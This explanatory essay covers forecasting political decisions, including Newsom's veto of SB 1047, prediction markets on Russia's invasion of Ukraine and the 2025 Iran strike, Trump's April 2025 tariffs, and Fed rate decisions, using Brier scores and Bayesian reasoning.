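The president's power to veto can change the law even when it isn't used. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, explain this with a model that places policies along a line. If current law is at 0, the president's favourite policy is at 3 and Congress's favourite is at 8, the president will sign any bill that is at least as close to 3 as current law is. That means any bill from 0 to 6 (in general, from q to 2p − q, where q is current law and p is the president's favourite). If Congress knows this and can't override a veto, it passes a bill at 6, which the president signs. Without the threat of a veto, Congress would have passed a bill at 8.

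When everyone knows what everyone else wants, this model produces no vetoes. Cameron and McCarty stress that a low veto rate therefore doesn't show that the veto is weak. They get vetoes by making Congress unsure of the president's position. If Congress believes the president's preferred policy is 3 when it is really 2, Congress passes a bill at 6. The president would accept nothing above 4, and so vetoes the bill.

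Vetoes are hard for outsiders to forecast. Some are for show. Legislators may provoke one to make a president look bad, and Franklin Roosevelt asked his aides for "something I can veto" to remind Congress of his power. Any other veto means that legislators misjudged what the president would do, even though they had staff, contacts and months in which to find out what he wanted. To predict those vetoes, outsiders have to spot the legislators' mistakes with less information than the legislators had.

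Bargaining also makes a veto rate hard to interpret. Suppose legislators are preparing 100 bills, and the governor dislikes 40 of them. If the governor warns them about 30 of those and they drop them, the governor receives 70 bills and vetoes 10, or 14%. A governor with the same tastes who gives no warnings receives all 100 bills and vetoes 40%. Newsom's veto rate could therefore be 14% because he likes most bills or because he dislikes many and tells legislators early.

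Veto rates don't count bills that were stopped by the threat of a veto. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that Connecticut's 2024 AI bill was stopped this way.

Bargaining doesn't explain every bill that disappeared after a threat, though. Obama's written threats rose from eight in his first Congress to 104 in his last, as Republicans took over the House and then the Senate. In August 2014 he promised to veto a House bill that he said couldn't pass the Senate. A threat like that carries no risk for a president and probably doesn't affect the outcome. The Congressional Research Service also didn't track whether legislators moved the contents of a threatened bill into another one.

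A forecaster should ask whether the governor bargained over the bill. If the governor's staff asked for changes and got them, the chance of a veto should be below the base rate. If the governor said nothing while the bill went through, the chance should be above it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom said very little in 2024 about SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. It would have required companies spending more than $100 million to train a model to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. The State Senate passed it 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to *In Support of SB 1047* by the computer scientist Aaronson.

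Shortly before the final vote, the writer Mowshowitz argued in *AI #78* that the bill's fate depended on Newsom, since California's legislators never override vetoes. He wrote that if Newsom made it known he would veto the bill, it probably wouldn't reach him, but "for now, he's not telling." The broadcaster KQED reported that Wiener later said the governor's office hadn't engaged with Wiener's office during that time. So the bill had missed the bargaining that normally stops bills the governor would veto from reaching his desk.

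Newsom had until 30 September to decide, and if he did nothing the bill would become law without his signature. The clearest public signal came on 17 September, when he appeared on stage with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. According to Fortune (2024), he spoke of the bill's "outsized impact" and the "chilling effect" it could have, particularly on open-source developers. But *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) notes that he also said that day that he hadn't made up his mind.

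By Washington's standards, Newsom's remarks were less than a veto threat. White House budget officials told Kernell that disapproval alone amounts to a veto "watch", a step below a warning. But the timing made Newsom's remarks more informative. A president who threatens a veto while Congress is still debating may be bluffing to win changes. California's legislators had finished their work by the end of August, so Newsom could no longer get amendments by criticising the bill.

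On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, traders in the market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* at one point gave a 77% chance to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law without a signature. A separate yes-or-no market there had a veto at 75%. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so these forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.06 (lower is better). A forecaster who had stuck to the 14% base rate would have scored 0.74.

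Manifold's traders weren't always that confident. A forum post from the same period was titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, which suggests a price near 50%. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Prices from different days in September would show which signals changed the traders' forecasts, but these snapshots are undated.

The closing forecasts for California's SB 1047 don't show how well anyone predicted Governor Newsom's veto, because they were recorded after he announced it. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) closed on 30 September, the day after the veto, with 118 forecasters giving the bill a 1% chance. Polymarket's contract also stayed open after the veto, in case legislators overrode it, and the last trades recorded in Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* put the chance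 of enactment at 0.1%. Polymarket's traders also bet only $554,000 in total on the bill, compared with $289 million on the next Fed chair.

### Did the base rate apply?

Going from a 14% base rate to a 75% forecast takes a lot of evidence. (Newsom's rate for 2019 to 2023, which is all that anyone could have used at the time, was also 14%.) Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he will veto / chance of the evidence if he will sign)

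The odds of a veto were 14 to 86, or 0.163, before the evidence and 75 to 25, or 3, after it. The factor in brackets must therefore be

3 / 0.163 ≈ 18

So whatever persuaded the traders had to be about 18 times likelier before a veto than before a signature.

That is a lot of weight to put on Newsom's lukewarm remarks on a stage. Three independent signals would be enough if each were 2.6 times as likely before a veto as before a signing. There were at least three candidates: Newsom's remarks, heavy lobbying by the industry, and the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. But these signals weren't independent. If one campaign against the bill had produced all three, a forecaster who gave each its full weight would count that campaign three times.

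Starting from a higher base rate makes 75% much easier to reach.

| Chance of a veto before the evidence | How many times likelier the evidence must be before a veto |
|---|---|
| 14% (all bills) | 18 |
| 18% (bills from the final days) | 14 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 50% | 3 |

People argued about this starting point while Newsom was deciding. The forum poster asked why anyone would put the chance of a veto far above 15%, since the bill hadn't seemed very controversial among California politicians. Polls favoured it, and Newsom might not want to look soft on big technology companies.

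One reply put the chance of a veto at 80% and rejected the base rate because the fight over this bill was unusual. Pelosi had denounced it, which she rarely if ever did to a fellow Democrat's state bill. Newsom was also thought to want the presidency, so he might need technology companies and national party leaders more than state legislators did. Another reply disputed that the bill was uncontroversial, because seven Democrats had voted against it and many others hadn't voted, which the commenter took as a polite no.

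The people who abandoned the base rate had the better argument, because most of the 1,206 bills that Newsom received that year attracted far less attention than this one, and LAist reports that he does block bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. But nobody appears to have published his veto rate for such bills, so 30% and 50% are both guesses. Other comparisons might have made a veto seem less likely. For example, MultiState counts 18 AI bills that he signed that year.

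The outcome was about five times as likely under the 80% forecast as under the 15% one. This is decent evidence for the 80% forecast, but it comes from a single bill.

Manifold's price may not have matched what its traders believed. One trader thought the chance of a veto was only 60% and described a bet on it as largely "an emotional hedge", meaning a bet that pays out when the news is bad. If many of the bill's supporters hedged this way, they pushed the price of a veto above their own estimates.

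### Newsom's reasons, and the next bill

To forecast Newsom's response to the next AI safety bill, people needed to know why he had vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doesn't believe this explanation and suggests that Newsom was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbyists or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, writes that nobody on either side took the explanation seriously, though the veto itself was no great shock.

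These explanations led to different forecasts. If lobbyists had got the veto they wanted, they would probably get it again. One trader commenting on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* predicted that "the people with real power" would get their veto next time too. If Newsom had objected to how the bill was written, or to not being consulted, a different bill might succeed. A commenter on *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* thought legislators would have to coordinate closely with him, "otherwise he will just veto it again".

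On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had also written. In 2026 Newsom held his first signing ceremony of the season for 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). The trader's prediction was wrong, although lobbyists may still have had influence if SB 53 required less of the companies than the vetoed bill.

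Forecasts of SB 53 are scarce. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%, apparently in the first half of that year, and later at 47%. These forecasts score 0.24 and 0.28, about the same as a coin flip. They also cover two steps, since legislators had to pass a bill before Newsom could sign it. If traders thought he was 86% likely to sign, which is his usual rate, then 51% implies a 59% chance that a bill would pass. If they thought passage was 80% likely, it implies a 64% chance that he would sign. Either belief is consistent with the price, which came from a market with fewer than 20 traders.

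In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, another law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, after negotiating changes to it. When Manifold's traders put California at 51%, they gave a New York AI safety bill in 2025 a 25% chance. That forecast scores 0.56 if the RAISE Act counts, but it's unclear whether the governor had to sign the bill, because the question's title is only about whether there will "be" one.

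### Does it help if the governor helped to write the bill?

Both governors helped shape these laws before signing them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he named three experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California develop rules for AI. Mowshowitz quotes a news report that Newsom was working with researchers on legislation he would be willing to support. SB 53 then drew on the group's recommendations. In Cameron and McCarty's model, legislators learn from such involvement roughly which policy the governor prefers and can write a bill the governor will accept. A forecaster who noticed this involvement had good reason to put the chance of a veto below 14%.

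However, SB 53 provides almost no evidence for this, because Newsom signs about 86% of bills anyway. A signature would be only 1 / 0.86, or about 1.16, times as likely if his involvement guaranteed it as if his involvement made no difference. It would take about 19 such signatures in a row to match the factor of 18 that traders needed for SB 1047.

Reintroducing a vetoed bill doesn't by itself make the governor more likely to sign it. Stocktonia (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before. A forecaster would also want to know how many reintroduced bills he signed, and how many of those his staff had worked on, but nobody seems to have counted.

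When a governor negotiates, the signature may become easier to predict while the contents of the law become harder to predict. Someone who forecast that Hochul would sign the RAISE Act was right, but might still have been wrong about what it would require of AI companies. Manifold's main market on SB 1047 addressed this problem by counting the bill as law only if it remained "substantively similar" and legislators hadn't "gutted" it. Under the same rule, forecasting the RAISE Act would have meant predicting how much Hochul would remove and how much the person settling the bets would allow.

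## Can anyone forecast whether a leader will order an attack or a tariff?

A leader considering an attack has no deadline, unlike a governor deciding whether to sign a bill, so forecasters have to judge both whether the leader will give the order and when. The leader also has good reason to hide the plan. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a good test because experts, governments and amateur forecasters all made public predictions over the same three months.

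### Who expected Russia to invade Ukraine?

American intelligence agencies warned early that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops, and the Washington Post reported the warning on 3 December 2021 (*Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*). In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Renz (2023) credits American and British agencies with correctly predicting that Russia would attempt a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They were less accurate about what would follow, and some American officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

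On Metaculus, where volunteers put probabilities on events without betting money, the crowd at first doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) opened on 11 December and drew 1,157 forecasters. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the crowd's forecast on five dates before the invasion.

The table also includes figures from two other sources. Clay Graubard, a master's student at Oxford who ran a forecasting website, described his own estimates in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022). The last row is the price on Insight Prediction, a small real-money exchange, which its founder reported in a post quoted in *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

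| Date | Forecaster | Chance of an invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| About 1 January | Graubard | 62% | 0.14 |
| 18 January | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| Start of February | Graubard | 88% | 0.01 |
| 12 February | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |
| 20 or 21 February | Graubard | 99% or more | 0.0001 or less |
| 22 February | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |
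| Eve of the invasion | Insight Prediction | 78% | 0.05 |

In mid-January, five weeks before the invasion, Metaculus' crowd gave it a 52% chance, a forecast that scores barely better than 50% would. Metaculus also calculated a forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records, and at one point before the invasion it was 14 percentage points lower than the crowd's.

Insight Prediction's price was too low partly because a single trader bought the vast majority of the "no" contracts in its invasion market. Trading in that market totalled nearly $400,000, which is small enough for one rich sceptic to hold the price down until an invasion begins.

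The record of Good Judgment's superforecasters is harder to assess. Graubard charted several platforms together, and Metaculus gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for most of the run-up, but the questions had different deadlines and definitions. Good Judgment Open (2021), which anyone can join, asked whether a NATO member would accuse Russia of invading by the end of May. Its 377 forecasters finished at 100% on the right answer, but that final figure dates from about the time the invasion began. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered Ukraine. Someone who expected a smaller operation could reasonably have given a high probability on one site and a low one on another.

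The superforecaster Robert de Neufville got it wrong at first. In January his answer was, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He told 80,000 Hours that he had made the mistake intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, which is assuming that other people see a situation as you do. He also partly defended the habit, since nobody could forecast anything if leaders were equally likely to do sensible and senseless things.

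Academics forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than their later reputation suggests. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked American scholars of international relations whether Russia would use force against Ukraine's military, or in new parts of the country, within a year. Of the 378 who answered between 16 December and 31 January, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know. Of the 60 regional specialists whose answers were available soon afterwards, 36 said yes. Only 11% of colleagues who were asked the same question about China and Taiwan said yes, so these scholars didn't expect war everywhere.

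Scholars' forecasts had also improved since late February 2014, when only 14% of the 905 polled expected Russian forces to intervene in Ukraine, according to Good Authority. The poll closed just before midnight on the 27th, and Russian forces controlled Sevastopol's airport the next day.

But the 56% is a share of votes, not a probability. If every scholar had put the chance at 60%, all of them would have said yes. The question was also broad enough that one new border clash would have counted, so the poll can't show how many expected an assault on Kyiv. *Data on IR scholars* argues that the specialists were behind any well-connected reader of the Washington Post, which had published the outline of the plan two weeks before the poll opened. That is harsh but seems fair, because a fifth of the specialists still said no.

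### Why did so many experts say no?

The experts who published forecasts seem to have been more sceptical of an invasion than those who answered the poll. In *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, Driedger and Polianskii (2023) reviewed prominent, mostly English-language forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion and found that the great majority called a full-scale attack unlikely. The forecasters usually argued that Vladimir Putin wouldn't order an invasion because heavy casualties, a grim occupation and severe sanctions would weaken his hold on power.

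A team at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, listed the costs of invading Ukraine and concluded that Putin was "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Victor Mironenko, who ran the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research, predicted "another Afghanistan". According to *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (Tuncdogan, 2025), the Russia expert Mark Galeotti wrote two days before the attack that wars between states were becoming rarer because they increasingly fail a basic cost-benefit test.

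These experts were right about the costs but wrongly inferred that these would deter Putin. Driedger and Polianskii offer two explanations for why they did not. One is risk acceptance, where a leader prefers a gamble to a safe option of equal expected value. The other is misplaced certainty, where a leader thinks the gamble is safer than it is.

Suppose a leader values victory at 10, defeat at −20 and not attacking at 0. Attacking has a positive expected value only if the chance of victory is above two-thirds. An analyst who puts that chance at 40% will forecast peace. The leader may attack anyway, either because advisers have promised a 90% chance or because the leader likes to gamble and will accept a 40% chance.

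A later study by Driedger found that the regime took bigger risks with each operation from Georgia in 2008 to Ukraine in 2022. Nobody had measured this trend before the invasion, and it is easier to see in hindsight.

The evidence for misplaced certainty looks stronger. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments froze them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. If Putin had foreseen the freeze and decided to invade Ukraine anyway, he would have wanted to move the money first, although moving it might have revealed the plan. The heads of American intelligence also say that Putin doubted the West would react forcefully, a view they base partly on conversations with him.

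Tuncdogan points out that what harms Russia does not necessarily harm Putin. After two decades in power, Putin had replaced most of the people who might have removed him, so he could survive a national disaster. His subordinates also had strong reasons to flatter him. This argument is persuasive about Putin but would be hard to apply to other leaders. Many long-serving rulers grow more cautious with age, as Tuncdogan admits, and a forecaster who expected all of them to start wars would raise many false alarms.

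Driedger and Polianskii say that the more successful forecasts considered several causes and stated their assumptions, much as Tetlock's foxes did. They judged this after the invasion, using a sample they chose for prominence, and few of the forecasts included numbers. The political scientist Henry Hale, for example, thought an invasion might not happen if Putin "understands all this, as one hopes he does." The caveat was wise, but readers can't tell from it whether Hale put the chance of war at 10% or 45%. Driedger and Polianskii say they had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, largely because of the costs.

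### Was the decision rational?

In *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mark Cancian argues that Putin made a risky but reasonable bet on the evidence available before the war. Polls showed a divided Ukraine, where 40% of people said they wouldn't defend the country. President Volodymyr Zelensky had an approval rating of about 31% and no military background. Russian forces had done well in Crimea and Syria, while Ukraine's had done badly in 2014 and still used mostly Soviet-era equipment. Six months before the invasion, the United States had let the Afghan government collapse, so Putin could expect any Western help to be slow.

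All five assumptions proved wrong, but Cancian thinks the war was close. Russia might have won if its troops had secured the airfield at Hostomel, outside Kyiv, or if Zelensky had accepted an American offer to help him flee. He also thinks analysts who call Putin deluded are excusing their own surprise.

This account and Driedger and Polianskii's agree that Putin expected an easier war than he got, but they disagree about whether he had good grounds for expecting it. Cancian has the better case on the balance of forces, because Western governments made the same mistake without courtiers to mislead them. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality". Driedger and Polianskii have the better case on sanctions, because plenty of outsiders warned that they would be severe and Putin seems to have discounted the warnings.

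If Putin's beliefs were reasonable, an outsider could have reconstructed them from published polls and military studies, then asked what a ruler who wanted Ukraine would do with that information. If flattery had distorted his beliefs, a forecaster would have needed to know who was briefing him and what they left out, which is much harder to learn from abroad.

Knowing more about how a war in Ukraine would go could make a forecast of Putin's decision worse. An analyst who correctly saw that Russia would struggle had a strong reason to doubt that Putin would invade, which someone who wrongly expected an easy victory did not have. The commentator Hanania predicted the war and then underestimated Ukrainian resistance. Forecasting an attack therefore requires predicting how the leader expects the war to go, including the leader's mistakes.

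Physical preparations can help forecasters because they can be observed without knowing what a leader is thinking. De Neufville changed his view in February partly because Russia was sending blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. A leader who is bluffing also wants to look serious, so such steps are evidence of an attack only to the extent that they are more common before real attacks than during bluffs. If leaders send blood supplies before nine in ten real attacks and during three in ten bluffs, seeing them triples the odds of an attack, which raises a 50% forecast to 75%.

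Graubard also followed the diplomacy, and towards the end he spent eight or nine hours a day on the question. He lowered his estimate during January, while Russia and the United States were holding serious talks, and raised it after the talks failed. He then struggled for days over whether to go from 96% to 99%. That step improves the Brier score by 0.0015 if the invasion happens and worsens it by 0.0585 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 97.5%. De Neufville thought 99% left too little room for things nobody had considered. Graubard wasn't sure the last few percentage points were worth 40 hours of work.

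### The strike on Iran in June 2025

Experts and forecasters disagreed again three years later, in June 2025, when Trump was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme. Many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article that Asterisk cites. Prediction markets put the chance of a strike that week at 58%. The strike happened, so the markets' forecast scores 0.18. An expert who had put the chance at 10% would have scored 0.81.

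The markets' advantage is probably smaller than those scores suggest. According to Asterisk, seven B-2 bombers were already on their way when the price was 58%, which would date that price to roughly the last day before the attack. Some of the buyers may have known about the bombers, since a few wallets won longshot bets on this strike in its final hours. Experts who earlier in the month dismissed the idea of an attack had less information. Even with the planes in the air, 58% may not have been too low, since Trump could still have called them back.

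The weekly price also didn't show which day the bombs would fall. Exchanges do offer narrower questions, and Asterisk counts 199 conflict markets that settle daily or weekly. To compare their prices with those of longer contracts, a forecaster needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

### How does a daily risk add up?

If the chance of an attack is h on each day that begins without one having happened, the chance of at least one attack within n days is

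1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The formula calculates the chance that every day passes without the event and subtracts it from 1. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a day, it gives these results.

| Days until the deadline | Chance of an attack by then |
|---|---|
| 30 | 79% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

So a forecaster can say "almost certainly not today" and "probably this month" without contradiction. The same formula can be used in reverse to convert a market price into a daily risk. If traders gave a 58% chance of a strike on Iran with seven days left and thought the risk was steady, their estimate implied a daily risk of about 12%.

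If the risk of an attack stays at 5% a day, the price of a 30-day contract should fall from 79 cents to 30 by the final week as quiet days pass. A price can even fall while traders are growing more worried. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents with 30 days left and 45 cents with 16 days left. The first price implies a risk of about 3.0% a day and the second about 3.7%. Had the daily risk stayed the same, the price would have fallen to 39 cents. A newspaper that reported "odds of attack fall to 45%" would wrongly suggest that traders had become less worried.

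In the Yemen markets analysed by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, average prices rose with the length of the period covered, from 10 cents for a single day to 25 cents for up to a week and 43 cents for longer. The averages come from 34, eight and 14 markets respectively, and include only trades from the first half of each market's life, to limit distortion from price movements near the end.

These averages don't fit one steady daily risk. At 10% a day, the chance of an attack within a full week would be 52%, about twice what traders paid for the windows of up to a week. But the median price for a single day was 4 cents. A risk of 4% a day gives 25% in a week and 44% in two weeks, very close to the averages for the longer windows. A few days when an attack looked imminent probably pulled up the single-day average. The match may be partly luck, since the windows varied in length and the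 markets didn't all cover the same attack. The sample contains only prices, so it can't show whether traders were right.

Secret knowledge pays best on single-day markets. At the average prices, someone who bet $1,000 and won would have made $9,000 on a single-day market and $1,325 on one of the longer ones. An outsider who is sure that an attack is coming but doesn't know when can lose on one single-day market after another before winning.

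### When the risk isn't steady

Leaders choose when to attack, so the risk is rarely the same from day to day. It may jump when the troops are ready, or drop during a summit. A day without an attack can also be evidence about the leader's intentions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leader has secretly decided to attack on one of the next ten days, each equally likely, and a 50% chance that there is no plan. After five quiet days, the chance of any attack has fallen to one in three. But the chance of an attack the next day has risen from 5% to 6.7%, its highest so far, because if there is a plan, fewer days remain in which to carry it out. A forecaster could therefore be correct in saying either that the risk has fallen or that it has risen, depending on the period the forecast covers.

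Metaculus' question about Ukraine had the opposite difficulty, because its deadline was so distant. On 22 February 2022, the crowd put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at 89%, with 312 days left. If the risk was spread evenly over those days, the chance of an invasion in the following week was only about 5%. But the 89% could also have meant that nearly everyone expected the attack within days. This second reading was much more plausible, since Russia couldn't keep so many troops in the field indefinitely, but readers couldn't tell that from the number alone. Only a second question with a short deadline could have shown how soon forecasters expected an invasion.

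### The tariffs of April 2025

A leader can withdraw a tariff after it takes effect, unlike a bombing that has already been carried out. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, with a basic rate of 10% from 5 April and higher rates for dozens of countries from 9 April. About 13 hours after the higher rates took effect, he kept the 10% tariff but suspended the higher rates for 90 days for every country except China, whose rate he raised.

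Investors expected neither the size of the tariffs nor the timing of the pause. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell about 12% between the closes of 2 and 8 April, then rose 9.5% on the 9th. But a pause had already been rumoured. On 7 April a false report that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China sent shares up sharply until the White House denied it. Two days later he announced such a pause, so the denial was a poor guide to what he would do.

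Share prices alone can't show how likely investors thought a pause was, because the calculation also needs the level they expected the index to reach if the tariffs lasted, which nobody observed. The index stood at about 4,983 before the pause and 5,457 at the end of the day he announced it. If investors expected lasting tariffs to take it to 4,800, the earlier level implied a 28% chance of a pause. If they expected 4,500, it implied about 50%.

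Traders on prediction markets bet on tariffs directly, which avoids this problem. Asterisk counts 196 markets on tariff policies, with $144 million in trading, and calls them the most valuable of the policy markets. In its view, they produce accurate information on which tariffs will take effect and at what level, but this opinion covers the whole group and doesn't show how well traders anticipated the reversal in April.

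Even a direct question has to define what counts. For example, the right answer to a question about the higher tariffs on countries other than China depended on the question's wording.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Trump announce them by 2 April? | Yes |
| Will they take effect by 9 April? | Yes |
| Will they be in force on 10 April? | No |
| Will he bring in higher rates for individual countries by the end of 2025? | Yes, in August, after revising them |

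For tariffs to be in force on 10 April, three things have to happen. If the chance of an announcement is 90%, the chance that the tariffs then take effect is 80%, and the chance that they last another day is 90%, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, even though each step is likely. Over a month, even a small daily risk of reversal adds up. If a president has a 3% chance of dropping a tariff on any given day, the tariff has only about a 40% chance of lasting 30 days.

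The chance that Trump would reverse his tariffs changed during April 2025, because the markets' reaction gave him a reason to retreat. He said afterwards that people had been getting "yippy". Investors who learn from this to expect a retreat may hold on to their shares the next time he announces a tariff. Prices would then fall less, he would feel less pressure, and the tariff would be more likely to stay.

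## Are central banks and high courts easier to forecast?

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets America's main interest rate, has twelve voting members, far fewer than a papal conclave. Yet by the day before a meeting, forecasters almost always know what it will do. So a small number of deciders isn't enough to make a decision unpredictable.

### A perfect record, one day ahead

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Fed staff paper, compares Kalshi's prices with the decisions of the Fed's rate-setting committee since 2022. On the day before every meeting, the outcome traders thought most likely was the one the committee chose. Fortune's *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* gives the period as 2022 "through June", presumably June 2025, which makes 28 meetings. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would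 get 28 in a row about one time in 20, so the market's true hit rate is probably above 90%.

A hit rate gives a favourite at 51% as much credit as one at 99%, so this record says little about the probabilities. It also makes Kalshi look better than its older rival, the futures market. A fed funds future pays out according to the average of the Fed's rate over a calendar month, so its price shows the rate that investors expect. FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME, turns that into probabilities. If the only possible outcomes are no change and a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, then

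chance of a rise = (expected rate − current rate) / 0.25

If the only possible outcomes are no change and a quarter-point rise, an expected increase of 0.20 points implies an 80% chance of a rise. But a 70% chance of a quarter-point rise and a 5% chance of a half-point rise also give an expected increase of 0.20 points, with only a 75% chance of a rise. Assuming just two outcomes can also produce odd results. On 4 December 2026, contracts implied a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point rise five days later and a 5.4% chance of a half-point rise, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). Those figures leave no chance that the Fed would keep rates unchanged, which few traders can have believed.

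On the day of the meeting, the futures missed the eventual rate by an average of 0.01 percentage points, while the outcome that Kalshi's prices made most likely was always correct. The difference is statistically significant, but Diercks and colleagues attribute it to one meeting, in September 2024, when a quarter-point and a half-point cut both looked possible and Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards the half point. The comparison also favours Kalshi, because the futures give an average of possible rates, which will rarely land exactly on a quarter point. The average from Kalshi's own prices also missed by 0.01 points. So there is no good evidence that Kalshi's traders knew more than the futures traders.

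Both groups have a lot of public information to work with. The Fed has a public inflation target of 2%, and anyone can read the inflation figures that the committee will debate. When annual inflation came in 0.1 percentage points above economists' forecasts, the interest rate that Kalshi's traders expected rose by 0.03 to 0.04 points the same day. No agency publishes comparable data on a president's opinion of someone like Rick Rieder. Fed officials also hint at what they may decide. Before the July 2025 meeting, remarks by two Fed governors raised the forecast chance of a cut to 25%, but a strong jobs report then lowered it, and the committee left rates unchanged.

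The Fed may also have made its own decisions easier to forecast. CME Group notes that recent chairs preferred not to surprise markets. If officials steer the price with speeches and then avoid contradicting it, a price of 95% on the eve of a meeting partly causes the decision. This feedback makes forecasts more accurate, so the perfect record partly reflects the Fed announcing its decisions early.

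### Do superforecasters beat the futures?

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasts, has long advertised its record of forecasting the Fed. Its page *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than the futures over 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the journalist behind that analysis as saying that superforecasters were also more accurate than the futures in 2023.

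Good Judgment's claims go further. Shortly before the December 2025 meeting, its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 99% chance, and the company said in *Superforecasting the Fed* that if the cut came, they would be about twice as accurate as both the futures and Polymarket. The Fed cut rates. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, the company reports that its forecasters also beat Polymarket over 25 central bank decisions. Beating both Polymarket and the futures isn't much more impressive than beating one of them, since the company says Polymarket's prices simply followed the futures.

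A lead of 30%, or even 100%, can be tiny in practice. Suppose futures prices imply an 85% chance of the eventual outcome and a superforecaster gives it 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.0225 and 0.0025, a ninefold difference, although both forecasts favored the same outcome. Futures prices can also include a premium that investors pay to insure against an unwelcome rate, so a forecaster could beat the futures by adjusting their prices for that premium, without any special insight into the Fed.

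The superforecasters' lead is still plausible, given how well they did in the tournament. It is also more useful than a last-minute win would be, because until the final days futures prices implied a lower chance of a December cut than the superforecasters gave. But two years contain just 16 Fed meetings, and these comparisons all predate Kevin Warsh becoming chair in May 2026.

### Months ahead, and under a new chair

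Diercks and colleagues found that 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professionals whom the New York Fed surveys. At the start of 2026, long-range market forecasts got the direction of rates wrong. Futures traders expected several cuts that year, but by June they were fully pricing in a rise by October, according to Siebert's *The Rogue Fed Signals Higher Rates* (2026). The Fed raised its rate in September to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase in three years.

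The war with Iran was one reason. It pushed up fuel and food prices, as KSL's *Warsh vows not to 'waver' on inflation* explains, and inflation accelerated until the early summer. Even when a committee reacts predictably to events, forecasting its decisions requires forecasting those events. To forecast September's interest rate in January, someone would have had to forecast whether Trump would attack Iran.

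Warsh set out to give forecasters less guidance. At his first meeting, in June, he indicated that significant changes were coming to how the Fed conducts policy, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting* (2026), and Siebert notes that he gave no rate projection of his own. *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that in July he repeated his pledge to avoid giving guidance on future rates. Western Asset's *June FOMC recap* (2026) says investors had widely expected the Fed to leave rates unchanged in June, and it did. The next three meetings were less straightforward to forecast. The table gives the market-implied chance of a quarter-point rise, with the Brier score (lower is better) in brackets.

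| Decision | Early price | Late price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 12.8%, 11 days before (0.02) | 35%, same day (0.12) | No change |
| 16 September | 48.4%, 36 days before (0.27) | 85.6%, 5 days before (0.02) | Rise |
| 28 October | 64.2%, a month before (0.41) | 7.2%, same day (0.01) | No change |

The early July figure comes from Fortune (2026) and the late one from CME Group. *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting* (Duprey, 2026) gives both prices for September, and *Divided Fed Chooses Patience, Leaves Rates Unchanged* (Howard, 2026) gives both for October.

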